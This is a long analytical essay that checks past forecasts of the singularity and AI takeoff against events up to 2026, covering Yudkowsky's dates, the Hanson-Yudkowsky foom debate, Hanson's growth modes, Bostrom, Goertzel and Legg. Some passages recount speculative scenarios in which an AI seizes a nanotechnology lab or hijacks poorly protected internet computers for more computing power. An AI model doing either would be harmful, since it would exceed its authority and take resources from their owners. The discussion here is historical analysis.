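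Yudkowsky put the chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020 at 95%, with even odds by 2012. He then moved the even-odds date to 2010 after hearing of new laboratory results and large investments. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, by the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel (2022), quotes an older essay in which Yudkowsky guessed "no later than 2010", three years earlier than the date he attributed to Drexler. As of December 2026, nobody has built the kind of nanotechnology he predicted. The forecast was wrong even by its 95% range, and it was the only reason for the 2010 deadline.

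The deadline also affected how much he worried about safety. He wanted precautions in the AI's goals once it could rewrite itself. But he thought the likely alternative to a singularity was the destruction of the world, and wrote that people were in no position to be "picky, at all" about the kind they got.

### The dates in order

| Written | Date given | Kind of date | Verdict by December 2026 |
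|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 2020 | Best guess | Passed and wrong |
| October 1999 | January 8, 2008 | Scenario he hoped for | Not a forecast |
| January 2000 | 2010, preferably 2005 | Target | Passed and wrong as a plan |
| January 2001 | About 2008, with a range up to 2020 | Forecast | Passed and wrong |
| About 2001, for the institute | 2005 to 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | Forecast, contingent on funding | Passed and wrong, with a dispute about the condition |

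In 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that the most realistic estimate for a seed AI to transcend was 2020, and that he expected a nanotechnological war before 2015. In the plan, 2020 is also his date for AI without any special effort. The 2010 target is consistent with that estimate, since the institute existed to bring the date forward.

In October 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) offered a more playful scenario in *The next 100 months*, in which the institute borrows the world's spare computing power for one day. The AI begins to rewrite itself at 9 a.m. and takes over a small nanotechnology laboratory at 10, and the singularity reaches the whole planet at 2 p.m., with "No time to panic." He presented this as the way people ought to run things, so it would be unfair to score the date, but it shows that he could picture the final stage taking five hours.

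By January 2001 Yudkowsky was making real forecasts. Jim Fehlinger, a member of the same mailing list, remarked that Yudkowsky's date for the singularity had moved from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008, before Fehlinger had paid off his mortgage. Yudkowsky (2001) did not dispute these dates in his reply, *What's in store for 2008?*, but warned Fehlinger to keep paying because the range still went up to 2020. He said 2025 was "so ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity" that Fehlinger could rely on the singularity having happened by then. Yudkowsky was more confident of this date than of his other early ones, and it was also wrong.

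The institute was more careful in its published guess. It said that its final-stage AI would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010", but called this "only a guess" that depended heavily on funding. Yudkowsky later explained that his real guess was 2008 to 2015, and that he had widened it to 2005 to 2020 so that the singularity seemed unlikely to fall outside the range. Like Vinge's window, the range therefore gives outer limits, but it is ten years narrower.

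The funding condition makes the verdict less certain. Yudkowsky once said he would have a reasonable chance of reaching the singularity by 2005 if he were given $100 million a year. The institute never had anywhere near that much money, so a defender could argue that the forecast is untested.

This defense is weak. In the plan, he had written that a couple of dozen people could probably reach the singularity if they had unlimited time, and by January 2001 he thought he knew how to build the AI himself. His range extended ten years past his main guess, so it should have allowed for poor funding. The institute also did not say how much money it needed, so no one can show that it received too little.

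### Why he moved the date to 2008

Yudkowsky gave Fehlinger four reasons for the change. The first was that he no longer thought the whole human race would have to link its computers to run a seed AI. He had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network", a cluster of ordinary computers that work together. He had already reduced the requirement once, when the plan replaced the world's spare computers with a rented supercomputer, partly because a public project would be an easy target for regulation.

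Nobody has built a seed AI from his design. Garfinkel knew of no promising later work that drew on it, although he had only skimmed the technical document.

The second reason, the slowness of neurons, explains why a cluster might be enough. Neurons fire no more than about 200 times a second, whereas a desktop processor of 2001 completed around a billion steps. In half a second, the brain can take only about a hundred steps in sequence, so it must do a great deal in each one. Yudkowsky compared this to running a spreadsheet on a 200-hertz processor, which would also take an enormous number of parallel parts. He concluded that the brain uses most of its power to make up for its slowness, and that a fast computer would not have to.

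Searching an alphabetical list of a million names shows how large the saving can be. A fast computer checks the name in the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the right one, and repeats, so it needs about 20 comparisons. A machine that has time for only one step must compare all million names at once, which is about 50,000 times as much work.

On this basis, Yudkowsky lowered his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by three or four orders of magnitude. He did not give his starting figure in the message. Lowering Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ operations a second by the same factor gives 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹, which ten to a hundred desktop computers of 2001 could supply.

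Not all thinking resembles a search through a sorted list, though. To recognize a face, a program has to examine many parts of a picture, and it can examine them at the same time without wasting work. Today's neural networks mostly do this kind of parallel work, which is why they run so well on graphics chips with thousands of processors.

The estimate was furthest off for training. A cluster that performed 10¹¹ operations a second would have needed nearly 100,000 years to train GPT-3. Developers have since found much more efficient training methods, but GPT-3 was well short of human-level AI.

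Yudkowsky's argument is stronger if it concerns only running a finished mind. A small language model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) needs about 8 billion operations to write each word or part of a word. The same cluster could in principle have written about a dozen of these a second. He may have been right that thinking takes much less computing than the brain uses but, like Moravec, he did not allow for the computing needed to produce the mind.

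His third reason was that nanotechnology had advanced much faster than he expected. Cognitive science, commercial AI and interest in the singularity had also exceeded his expectations, but by less. Nanotechnology mattered both as a threat and as a source of hardware. In the plan, he had suggested designing a crude "brute-force" AI in advance to run on the immensely powerful computers that molecular machines would build. Chip makers kept improving silicon, but nobody built the computers he had envisioned.

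The fourth reason was a change in the question Yudkowsky was asking, not in technology. He had previously asked how ludicrous it was to think he would ever collect Social Security, and now asked how soon he had to act on anything he wanted to get done before the singularity. Answering the first question requires a year by which the singularity will almost certainly have happened, while answering the second requires the earliest year in which it might happen. Part of the move from 2025 to 2008 may therefore reflect a switch from the late end of his range to the early end, rather than a change in what he believed.

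### From building AI to making it safe

The institute dropped much of the plan soon after Yudkowsky published it. He had argued that a mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding, and that only an industry and volunteers around the world could work fast enough. In a note added after the institute's founding, he wrote that the industry might be unnecessary. A private research team would design the seed AI in three stages and not release its code, with the original plan as a fallback. He attributed the change to a better understanding of seed AI, and he was still defending the idea of a small team in a debate with Hanson in 2008.

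The discarded version was closer to what happened. It called for "scalable software", which keeps improving as computing power is added, and for commercial demand that would pay for faster chips. Both describe the AI industry of the 2020s well, although they came about without Flare, Aicore or the institute.

Flare remained unfinished. In documentation from 2001 that Garfinkel quotes, its developers promised "concepts in Flare that have never been seen before" and expected to solve problems that no other language could realistically handle. Yudkowsky had planned to write early versions of Aicore in Python, the language most AI researchers now use, but he regarded anything short of the full Flare as a hack for AI work.

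The institute's purpose changed more slowly. In 2001 it published *Creating Friendly AI*, about how to give an AI goals that are good for people, and in 2004 it published *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, about what those goals might be. But it had not yet given up on building the AI. Around 2005, in a text for people who wanted to join the project, Yudkowsky wrote that his latest theory might let the institute succeed with fewer programmers, if they were brilliant. He thought the theory of AI was "a lot easier than the practice".

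The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (August 2011) gives its mission as ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence "benefits society", whoever creates it. The institute had earlier set a target date for a seed AI, but this plan contains no schedule for one. Instead, it lists the prospects for human-level AI among the subjects that the researchers should study.

The institute was also working on a much smaller scale than the original plan required. It expected an extra $500,000 a year to pay for two more full-time researchers, a summer program and prizes. Its annual conference drew about a thousand people. Yudkowsky was writing books on rationality and was to return to research on Friendly AI afterward.

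At the end of 2012 the institute sold its conference and the rights to its name to Singularity University, an unrelated company, and in January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It never built a seed AI. By 2025 Yudkowsky, who had once hoped to build superintelligence quickly, was calling for an international ban on its development.

### The argument over what the miss shows

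Garfinkel cites these forecasts as evidence that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. He thinks they show that Yudkowsky expected AI much too soon, put too much faith in one route to it, and thought too highly of his own technical insights. Garfinkel was responding to Yudkowsky's more recent view that AI will almost certainly kill everyone, and saw a parallel with the earlier fear of nanotechnology. He acknowledged that he had picked unfavorable examples and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better.

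Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected to the comparison. The institute had called its date a guess, and he read the range of 2005 to 2020 as about a 70% interval, leaving a 30% chance of being wrong. He did not think 2020 was a crazy forecast to make in 2000, since AI might have come sooner if chips had improved faster and more talented people had entered the field. Yudkowsky had also been very young, and Habryka compared the criticism to digging up somebody's school essays. Yudkowsky says on his website that readers should treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

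Garfinkel had mentioned Yudkowsky's age himself, but thought twenty was not all that young. Yudkowsky had also founded an organization and spent years working on the problem, which few people do because of a school essay. Another reader added that disowning a forecast does not remove it from a person's record. Garfinkel objected that the disavowal addressed a different mistake. Yudkowsky had written at length about failing to see how hard it would be to make AI safe, but much less about why his dates were wrong.

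Yudkowsky's words to Fehlinger count against Habryka's view of the hedging. The institute's page was cautious, but in the same period Yudkowsky told Fehlinger, who had a mortgage, that he could rely on the singularity by 2025. That assurance is hard to reconcile with a 30% chance of missing a range that ended in 2020. Yudkowsky's later account of how he set the range also suggests that he meant it to be safe.

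Habryka is more convincing about how much the episode can prove. Most of the dates in the table rest on the same two beliefs, that nanotechnology was close and that a few insights would be enough to build a mind, so they are not as many separate failures as they appear. They are better evidence about Yudkowsky at 21 than at 42, his age when Garfinkel criticized him. But his youth doesn't excuse everything. At about 25 he was still recruiting a handful of brilliant programmers to build the AI, and his disavowal does not cover the text in which he did so.

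In his 2021 essay, Yudkowsky made fun of his younger self as "a certain teenaged futurist" and quoted his 1999 prediction of 2020. He admitted the mistake and said it was unfair to expect probabilities from a forecaster in 1999, when almost nobody used them for such questions. But in his own plan he had given percentages for nanotechnology and written that "beliefs should be expressed in curves and probabilities, not scalars and certainties".

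He also argued that being plainly wrong had helped him because he noticed the error, while someone who had made the same bad guess as a range of decades might never have learned from it. By 2021 he no longer made forecasts that could fail so plainly. He wrote that he considered "naming particular years" harmful to thinking, and he declined to turn his intuitions about when AI would arrive into probabilities.

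## The prediction that a small team would do it

By 2008 Yudkowsky no longer tied his hopes to a particular year, but he still expected a small group with a few deep insights to build an AI that would pull far ahead of the rest of the world. That year he debated the idea on the blog Overcoming Bias with Robin Hanson, the economist who had earlier criticized Moravec's forecasts. They debated it again in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both debates. "Foom" was their word for a sudden leap in an AI's abilities.

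Yudkowsky thought the leap would take "weeks or hours rather than years or decades" and would happen inside one AI instead of across the economy. Hanson later wrote, in a passage that Luke Muehlhauser quotes, that this would require one small team's AI to become better than the entire rest of the world at some mix of innovating and stealing resources. Everyone else, including other AIs, would be working at the same things.

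### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky's main argument was that recursive self-improvement would break with all earlier progress, because the AI would improve its own ability to make improvements. An AI that devised a better way to store memories could install it in itself and tackle the next problem with a better memory. He compared this to a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest receives $30 over three years, while one who uses it to buy more bonds gets compound growth.

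He doubted that anyone could calculate an AI's path from such equations, but he expected one of two outcomes. A weak AI would stall, like a compiler that makes its own code 50% faster and then can improve it no further. A stronger one would pass the threshold at which each improvement leads to more than one other, and its intelligence would grow explosively. Steady growth would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought very unlikely.

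This makes the middle path, where growth neither stalls nor explodes, look narrower than it is. Any power between 0 and 1 also leads to it in the version of Kurzweil's model where each discovery makes the next one harder to find. People might still find the growth too fast to follow, depending on constants that nobody knew.

Yudkowsky drew his evidence from evolution. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times, yet people can do vastly more than chimpanzees. The later steps in human evolution also did not take ten times as long as the earlier ones. He concluded that natural selection, which has no insight, had not run into diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence. Hanson instead thought people became powerful because language let them accumulate knowledge, and that modern society would easily outcompete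 an isolated group with somewhat better brains.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed in the same way about Cyc, Lenat's project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. Hanson admired it and thought that AIs learned slowly mainly because they had so little knowledge. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't fear Cyc even if a million programmers worked on it with a computer the size of the moon, because it stored words without understanding them. In 2011 he guessed that existing AI was about ten insights, or perhaps only one or two, away from AI that would rapidly improve itself.

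Yudkowsky thought that an AI built on the right insights would not need much hardware. He granted that Moravec had "more or less nailed" the growth of computing power, but suspected that a desktop computer of 2008, or even of 1996, could run a mind roughly as formidable as a person's. He called this a very rough guess. He also thought that an AI improving too slowly on a thousand processors could speed up by renting more, or by taking over poorly protected computers on the internet.

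Finally, he expected the gains to stay with the team that made them. AI programs in 2008 had so little in common that developers could hardly ever move learned knowledge from one to another. Even two AIs with the same code would store the idea of an apple in effectively different languages if each had learned it separately.

### Hanson's case

Hanson asked readers to imagine being investors considering UberTool, a made-up company. It would use its tools to improve one another, keep the results to itself, and emerge able to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince them that it had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

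The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. The tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson concluded that most tools need a few big insights and also thousands of small ones from a large community of builders and users.

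Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak to count, because a computer mouse doesn't change its user's brain. Hanson distrusted arguments that apply only to an unprecedented event, and wanted to rely on ideas that had already worked on familiar events. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have used that rule to predict human intelligence before it existed. Hanson conceded that observers at the time might not have had enough evidence to predict it.

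Hanson also calculated that if a project found twenty deep insights in a row, each doubling its AI's effectiveness, the AI would become about a million times as effective (2²⁰). He thought even this would be "nowhere near enough" to take over the world, and he saw no sign in AI research of so many powerful insights close together. In 2010 he compared a mind to a city. A city works well by getting countless details right, he argued, so nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to let one city suddenly overtake all the others.

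He and Yudkowsky agreed that a lead grows if success depends on a few crucial choices and if earlier wins help to produce later ones, and that it shrinks if information leaks and competitors share standards. They disagreed about which of these factors would matter most in AI.

Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts, described how a lead might grow. A company with the first affordable artificial researchers could put them to work on making cheaper ones, and would get more research for its money than its rivals. Hanson objected that a company that uses its own product gives up the income from selling it. Shulman replied that selling the technology would let competitors copy it, so keeping it in-house for a while could be worth more.

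### The two forecasts and the companies of 2026

Neither man gave a full set of numbers, but their views had clear implications.

| | Yudkowsky | Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| Team | One small group with deep insights | Many firms and a large community of developers |
| Money | Within reach of a small private project | An industry with paying customers |
| Computing | A desktop computer or a midsize cluster | Vast computing resources |
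| Competitors | None close to the leader | Several, with none far ahead |
| Speed | Weeks or hours, once the AI improves itself | Years |

Hanson was right about the size of the effort. OpenAI and Anthropic each employ thousands of people, and Altman said that training GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, cost more than $100 million. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, puts capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion. Three leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

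Small groups did have deep insights, but others came to use them too. In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Developers everywhere adopted it, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by trial and error to reason at length before it answers. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model that anyone could download.

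Several companies are now close together at the front of AI development. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* pointed out in late 2026 that OpenAI had pulled ahead on a combined index of AI benchmarks after speeding up in 2024, and that Anthropic caught up after a similar speedup in late 2025. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* of "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". The best models that anyone can download are Chinese and trail the leaders by some months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the American lead over China is far too short to allow a slowdown of many years.

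The companies do keep more to themselves than Hanson's picture suggests. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic had three unreleased models in the second half of 2026, and the one from November was well ahead of its best public model. This looks like the start of Shulman's scenario, especially as AI now speeds up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examines that speedup, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the report to avoid helping competitors. But OpenAI also had an unreleased model from November, so secrecy had not given one company the sole lead.

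AI progress has been fast. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the pace changing in April 2024. That near-doubling is large for an industry, but it is much closer to what Hanson expected than to a leap in a few weeks.

### Training with fewer than 10²⁶ operations

The evidence on computing is more mixed. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He gave most of the credit to better algorithms.

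This supports Yudkowsky's long-held view that methods would matter more than machines. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimates that algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress in AI. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an example from Kaplan's data. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but their scores on Anthropic's index of abilities rose from 130 to 133 and then 140 because of later training by trial and error.

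Better algorithms also matter for the feedback loop, because if progress mainly required larger data centers, a self-improving AI would have to wait for people to build them. Anthropic's cofounder Sam McCandlish says in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that progress may speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much.

10²⁶ operations is still a huge amount of computing, about 300 times what OpenAI used for GPT-3. A good desktop computer of 2008 performed perhaps 10¹¹ operations a second, so it would have needed about 32 million years. Yudkowsky's guess, like his 2001 estimate, did not allow for training.

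One of Nvidia's H100 chips does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs $140 million, before salaries and failed experiments. The economist James Miller, another guest in the debate, came closest to this figure. He imagined a group that spent $300 million on rented computing to create the first "bot", meaning an emulated human brain. He also predicted that years before such machines transformed the economy, many people would expect them to.

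$140 million is far more than the old Singularity Institute could have paid, but hundreds of companies could afford it. This supports Hanson's expectation of many competitors, if they can learn the methods. A smaller team with a better idea might also succeed. By Moravec's estimate, a brain performs about 6 × 10²² operations in its first twenty years, less than a thousandth of 10²⁶, so learning with much less computation seems possible, although some of the brain's abilities come from evolution.

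*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If that continued for almost ten years, a 2008 desktop could do in one year what now takes 10²⁶ operations. But in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that this extrapolation is unsafe because many new methods help a lot in large training runs and hardly at all in small ones. In his invented example, a method makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient but a run of 10²⁰ operations only 1.1 times as efficient. A team in a basement could have the right idea, test it on its own computers and see almost no benefit.

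Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that Kaplan's figure covers most of the year's Claude models but not all of them, and he guessed that the largest had used more.

### How people have judged the debate

Hanson counted the 2011 live debate as a "win", but added in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* that this probably meant little because contrarians usually win such events.

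The most detailed assessment is *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a LessWrong post that judges, topic by topic, whose readers would have been more surprised by later events. It favors Yudkowsky on Cyc, which language models have far surpassed, and on his belief that AI would arrive before emulated brains. It favors Hanson on the importance of computing power and on how easily developers share methods and learned knowledge. Overall, it concludes that Hanson probably did a little better.

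Readers disagreed even about some of the topics that the post treats as clear. One thought it should have sided with Yudkowsky on shared knowledge, because companies mostly train each new model from scratch. Another replied that developers routinely train small models on the answers of larger ones. This passes on abilities, but through ordinary text, so Yudkowsky may have been right that an AI's internal concepts are hard to transfer but wrong that this would keep its advantages local.

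Another reader asked whether AI would have progressed faster if someone had sent modern AI chips back to 2008, or only the transformer paper and other recent research. The reader thought the research would have helped more, because people in 2008 did not know what to do with so much computing power. The post's author countered with the example of AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. Its designers succeeded largely by running an old method on graphics chips.

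Yudkowsky thinks events have supported his view. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any person without studying any human games, and he took this as evidence that accumulated human knowledge matters little. Hanson called it very weak evidence, because he had always allowed for quick progress in narrow tools. Language models are evidence for Hanson's view, because they learn from a large share of everything people have written. Google's report on its 2023 model PaLM 2 credits 18 people for work on the data, more than it credits for designing the network.

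Yudkowsky also says that models such as GPT-3 turned out simpler and more general than even he had expected, whereas Hanson had expected many specialized systems. The LessWrong post reports no clear prediction of simplicity in the debate. But Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that an AI able to do biological research like a person could also learn many other jobs, and the breadth of today's models supports that claim.

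Yudkowsky was much further from the truth about the method. In 2008 he mocked the plan to raise enough venture capital to match the brain's computing power and then run the best available neural networks on it. He thought such plans let people believe they could build AI without understanding intelligence. The leading companies did roughly this, and they still don't fully understand how their models work. Yudkowsky has since attributed the heavy use of computing to the "cognitive limitations of the researchers rather than a basic fact about computer science". That may be true, but his forecast was about what researchers would do, so it was still wrong.

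Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says Hanson's position has become less relevant because he expected emulated brains to come first. It names the AI researcher Paul Christiano as the new leading defender of gradual progress. So one can argue for many competitors and steady growth without sharing Hanson's views on emulation or Cyc.

Others think it is too early to say who won. One commenter on the LessWrong post would postpone judgment on most of the topics, because Yudkowsky expected the world to change greatly once an intelligence explosion began. A later reviewer suggested that forecasts may have been closer to astrology if people still dispute their outcome after the event.

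In 2008, Yudkowsky allowed that programmers with only partial insight might use huge amounts of hardware to push an AI smoothly up to average human ability, but he thought this unlikely and said it would count against him "to some degree". AI has developed in much this way so far. He ruled out that programmers could push the AI past the smartest people and see it keep improving smoothly, with no explosion. That part of his forecast is still open because AI does not yet surpass people in all areas.

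## Forecasts by Bostrom, Hanson, Goertzel and Legg

Hanson argued in 2008 that no single AI would suddenly leap ahead of the rest of the world, but he thought the world economy as a whole might suddenly start growing much faster. He based this on economic history. Bostrom based his forecast on estimates of the brain's computing power, Ben Goertzel on confidence in his own AI design, and Shane Legg on trends in computing and research on how the brain learns.

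### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. His preferred version has three modes of growth (hunting, farming and industry), each with its own fixed doubling time. He added the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode for comparison.

| What was growing | Doubling time | Speed-up over the mode before |
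|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Hunting economy | 224,000 years | About 150 times |
| Farming economy | 909 years | About 250 times |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | About 140 times |

If the next mode brings a similar speed-up, its doubling time would be between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks, which is 6.3 years (about 329 weeks) divided by each of these three speed-ups. Even at 2.3 weeks, the economy would double almost 23 times in a year and grow several millionfold.

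Hanson estimated when the next growth mode would begin by counting how many times output had doubled in each era. His 2008 essay *Economics Of The Singularity*, written for a special issue of IEEE Spectrum, gives nine doublings for hunting, seven for farming and ten so far for industry, which would make the next mode "already overdue". Brains doubled 16 times, and if industry does the same, the next mode would begin around 2075. But six more doublings at the 15 years he gave for the current economy would take until 2098, so the 2075 date would require ordinary growth to speed up first.

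The dates vary widely with the method. The 1998 paper, as revised in May 2000, gives sample dates from 1963 to 2162. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a mailing-list post of June 1998, Hanson (1998) thought the change might come within about 50 years, with a doubling time of between one month and four years. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, from the same month, Hanson (1998) used a different model, based on the supply of and demand for investment, and got roughly a century and a half.

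Hanson also tested his curves by fitting them only to data from before 1900. The preferred version then predicted that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, when it grew 37-fold, and it put the full arrival of the industrial mode at about 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time, 6.4 years, was almost unchanged. He concluded that his method was better at estimating growth rates than dates.

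The 2020 date can also be tested against growth rates. In his formula, total output is (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a), where x is the contribution of the older modes, y is the contribution of industry, and a sets how abruptly industry takes over from the older modes. When x and y are equal, the economy grows at the average of their two rates. Industry's rate is about 11% a year and farming's is close to zero, so the world economy should have been growing at about 5.5% a year around 2020, and slowly speeding up. It has grown by only 3 to 3.5% a year since 2000, a rate that doubles output in twenty years or more.

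This weakens the 6.3-year figure but barely changes the forecast. Applying the speed-ups for farming and industry to a doubling time of twenty years instead gives a new doubling time of four to seven weeks. Hanson made a similar slip in the magazine essay, where he wrote that an economy that doubles every 15 years would soon double in "somewhere from a week to a month". The speed-ups of 60 to 250 he used there give 3 to 13 weeks.

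A more serious problem is that Hanson extrapolated from only three speed-ups, one of which compares the growth of an economy with growth in brain size. Karnofsky points out on his blog Cold Takes that the much faster growth since the Industrial Revolution could also come from continuous acceleration, in which case there are no separate modes to count. Hanson was fairly modest himself, writing in another version of the abstract that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. The magazine essay opens more boldly, with "I expect", but he explained on Overcoming Bias that his last draft had said only that such a change "may" come.

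Hanson's "singularity" is a jump in the economic growth rate. He thought machines that merely matched people at most mental work would be enough to cause it, because factories can make machine workers much faster than parents can raise human ones. His forecast is still open. AI companies have grown very quickly, but world economic growth had shown no such jump by December 2026.

### Bostrom's case for the first third of the century

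In the first version of his paper, Bostrom (1997) wrote that it "attempts to outline the case for believing" that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the 21st century. He explained in a March 2008 postscript that he had chosen the word "case", which is easy to mistake for a prediction, deliberately, since one could also make a case against. All things considered, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

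The hardware part of Bostrom's argument starts from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. His lower estimate of the brain's processing power was Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ operations a second. He calculated the upper estimate by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. He rounded the result, 2.5 × 10¹⁷, down to 10¹⁷, but his predicted dates fit the unrounded number.

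| Operations a second | Date if speed doubles every 12 months | Date if every 18 months | When a supercomputer got there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 2004 | 2008 | 2005 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2015 | 2024 | 2018 (2020 for 2.5 × 10¹⁷) |

Both dates were right. Bostrom had based them on Moore's law, which he warned had little predictive power beyond about 2012, well before the second date. He also correctly expected leading AI laboratories to have such machines within another ten years.

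For the software, he proposed copying the brain's principles but not its details. He argued that the cortex has little built-in specialization. When researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing, that area learned to respond to visual features, and people who have been blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. If a few general learning rules produce most of the cortex's abilities, engineers need to discover only those rules and a suitable starting structure, then supply experience through cameras and microphones. He made a "wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough in fifteen years, by 2012.

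The general idea has held up, since today's AI systems also get most of their abilities from simple learning rules and a lot of data. But Bostrom was wrong about the details. He thought that backpropagation, the standard way to train a neural network by passing its errors backward through the layers, worked for a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well", and he expected AI to need methods closer to the brain's. In 2012, the year he had guessed, AlexNet succeeded with 650,000 artificial neurons trained by backpropagation, and developers still use the method for the largest language models. Bostrom was right about the hardware but wrong about the training method, though less wrong than Moravec.

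The other postscripts are mostly about hardware. In 2000 Bostrom thought it was advancing somewhat faster than expected. In 2005 he noted that simulating a whole brain in the same fine detail as one project's simulation of neurons would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, a hundred times his upper estimate. In both 2005 and 2008 he saw no major breakthrough in general AI. Hardware was on schedule but general AI was not, which is consistent with a probability below 50%.

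Superintelligence may still arrive by 2033, though Bostrom thought this less likely than not. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes a remarkable run of AI results that November, but reports that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. Bostrom's definition also requires wisdom and social skills beyond those of the best people. His *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2000) made a safer claim, that human-level machine intelligence "might well appear within the next half century", which means by 2050.

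### Goertzel's ten years, if we really tried

In a 2006 talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", the AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave that timeline on the condition that people really tried. Futurismic's *The AI Manhattan Project* (2007) reports a related claim that a project on the scale of the wartime atomic bomb effort could produce "viable general AI in less than a decade". The writer remarked that Goertzel probably had a vested interest, as the head of an AI company. That company was Novamente, and the profile *Ben Goertzel* also lists him as the Singularity Institute's director of research.

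Novamente's design stored the AI's knowledge in a single network. Different programs worked on that network to reason logically under uncertainty, evolve small pieces of code and direct attention. Goertzel expected each method to help the others when they got stuck. The company tested parts of the design on animated pets in virtual worlds. In 2008 Goertzel released some of the code as an open-source project called OpenCog. Its supporters thought the design needed time and money but no major conceptual breakthrough. Neither project received funding on the scale of the atomic bomb project or produced human-level AI.

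Goertzel's forecast depended on a serious effort, so it would remain untested if that effort never began. But at the Singularity Institute's annual conference in 2009, he said he had just seven years left, as The New Atlantis (2009) reported from the audience. This implies that the effort had begun in 2006, since otherwise he would still have had ten years. He may only have been joking about his old title, but if the remark was a countdown, it ended in 2016 and the forecast was wrong.

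Goertzel's forecast is conditional, so it is still open, but other people's efforts provide some evidence. Google bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014 and OpenAI started in 2015, so both have had more than ten years and a great deal of money without reaching a singularity. Goertzel could reply that their early budgets were far below that of the atomic bomb project, which cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or more than $30 billion today. Spending on AI reached that level only in the 2020s, so if the ten years are counted from 2023, for example, they end in 2033.

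That reply supports the claim that money and effort could produce general AI within a decade, but it doesn't support Novamente's design, because nearly all of the money went to large neural networks. Nobody has tested whether his design would have worked with proper funding, and OpenCog's modest results over the years are only weak evidence that it wouldn't have. The condition "if we really tried" was also too vague to be useful. It specified no amount of money or number of people, so a supporter can always blame a delay on lack of effort.

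### Legg's distribution

Legg was a researcher in London at the end of 2009, the year before he cofounded DeepMind. For a decade he had predicted that roughly human-level AI would arrive in 2025. In his annual review of predictions, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) assigned probabilities to a range of years. The most likely year was still about 2025, but the average was 2028 because he gave some probability to the 2030s. He was 90% confident that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. He also predicted that skeptics would deny it had happened when it did.

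Secondhand accounts sometimes simplified or altered the forecasts. Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009) put "2025!" in its headline, though it gave the full range underneath. Fortune (2025) wrote that Legg had for decades given 2028 as his median, but in 2009 he called 2028 the mean, and his earlier date was 2025.

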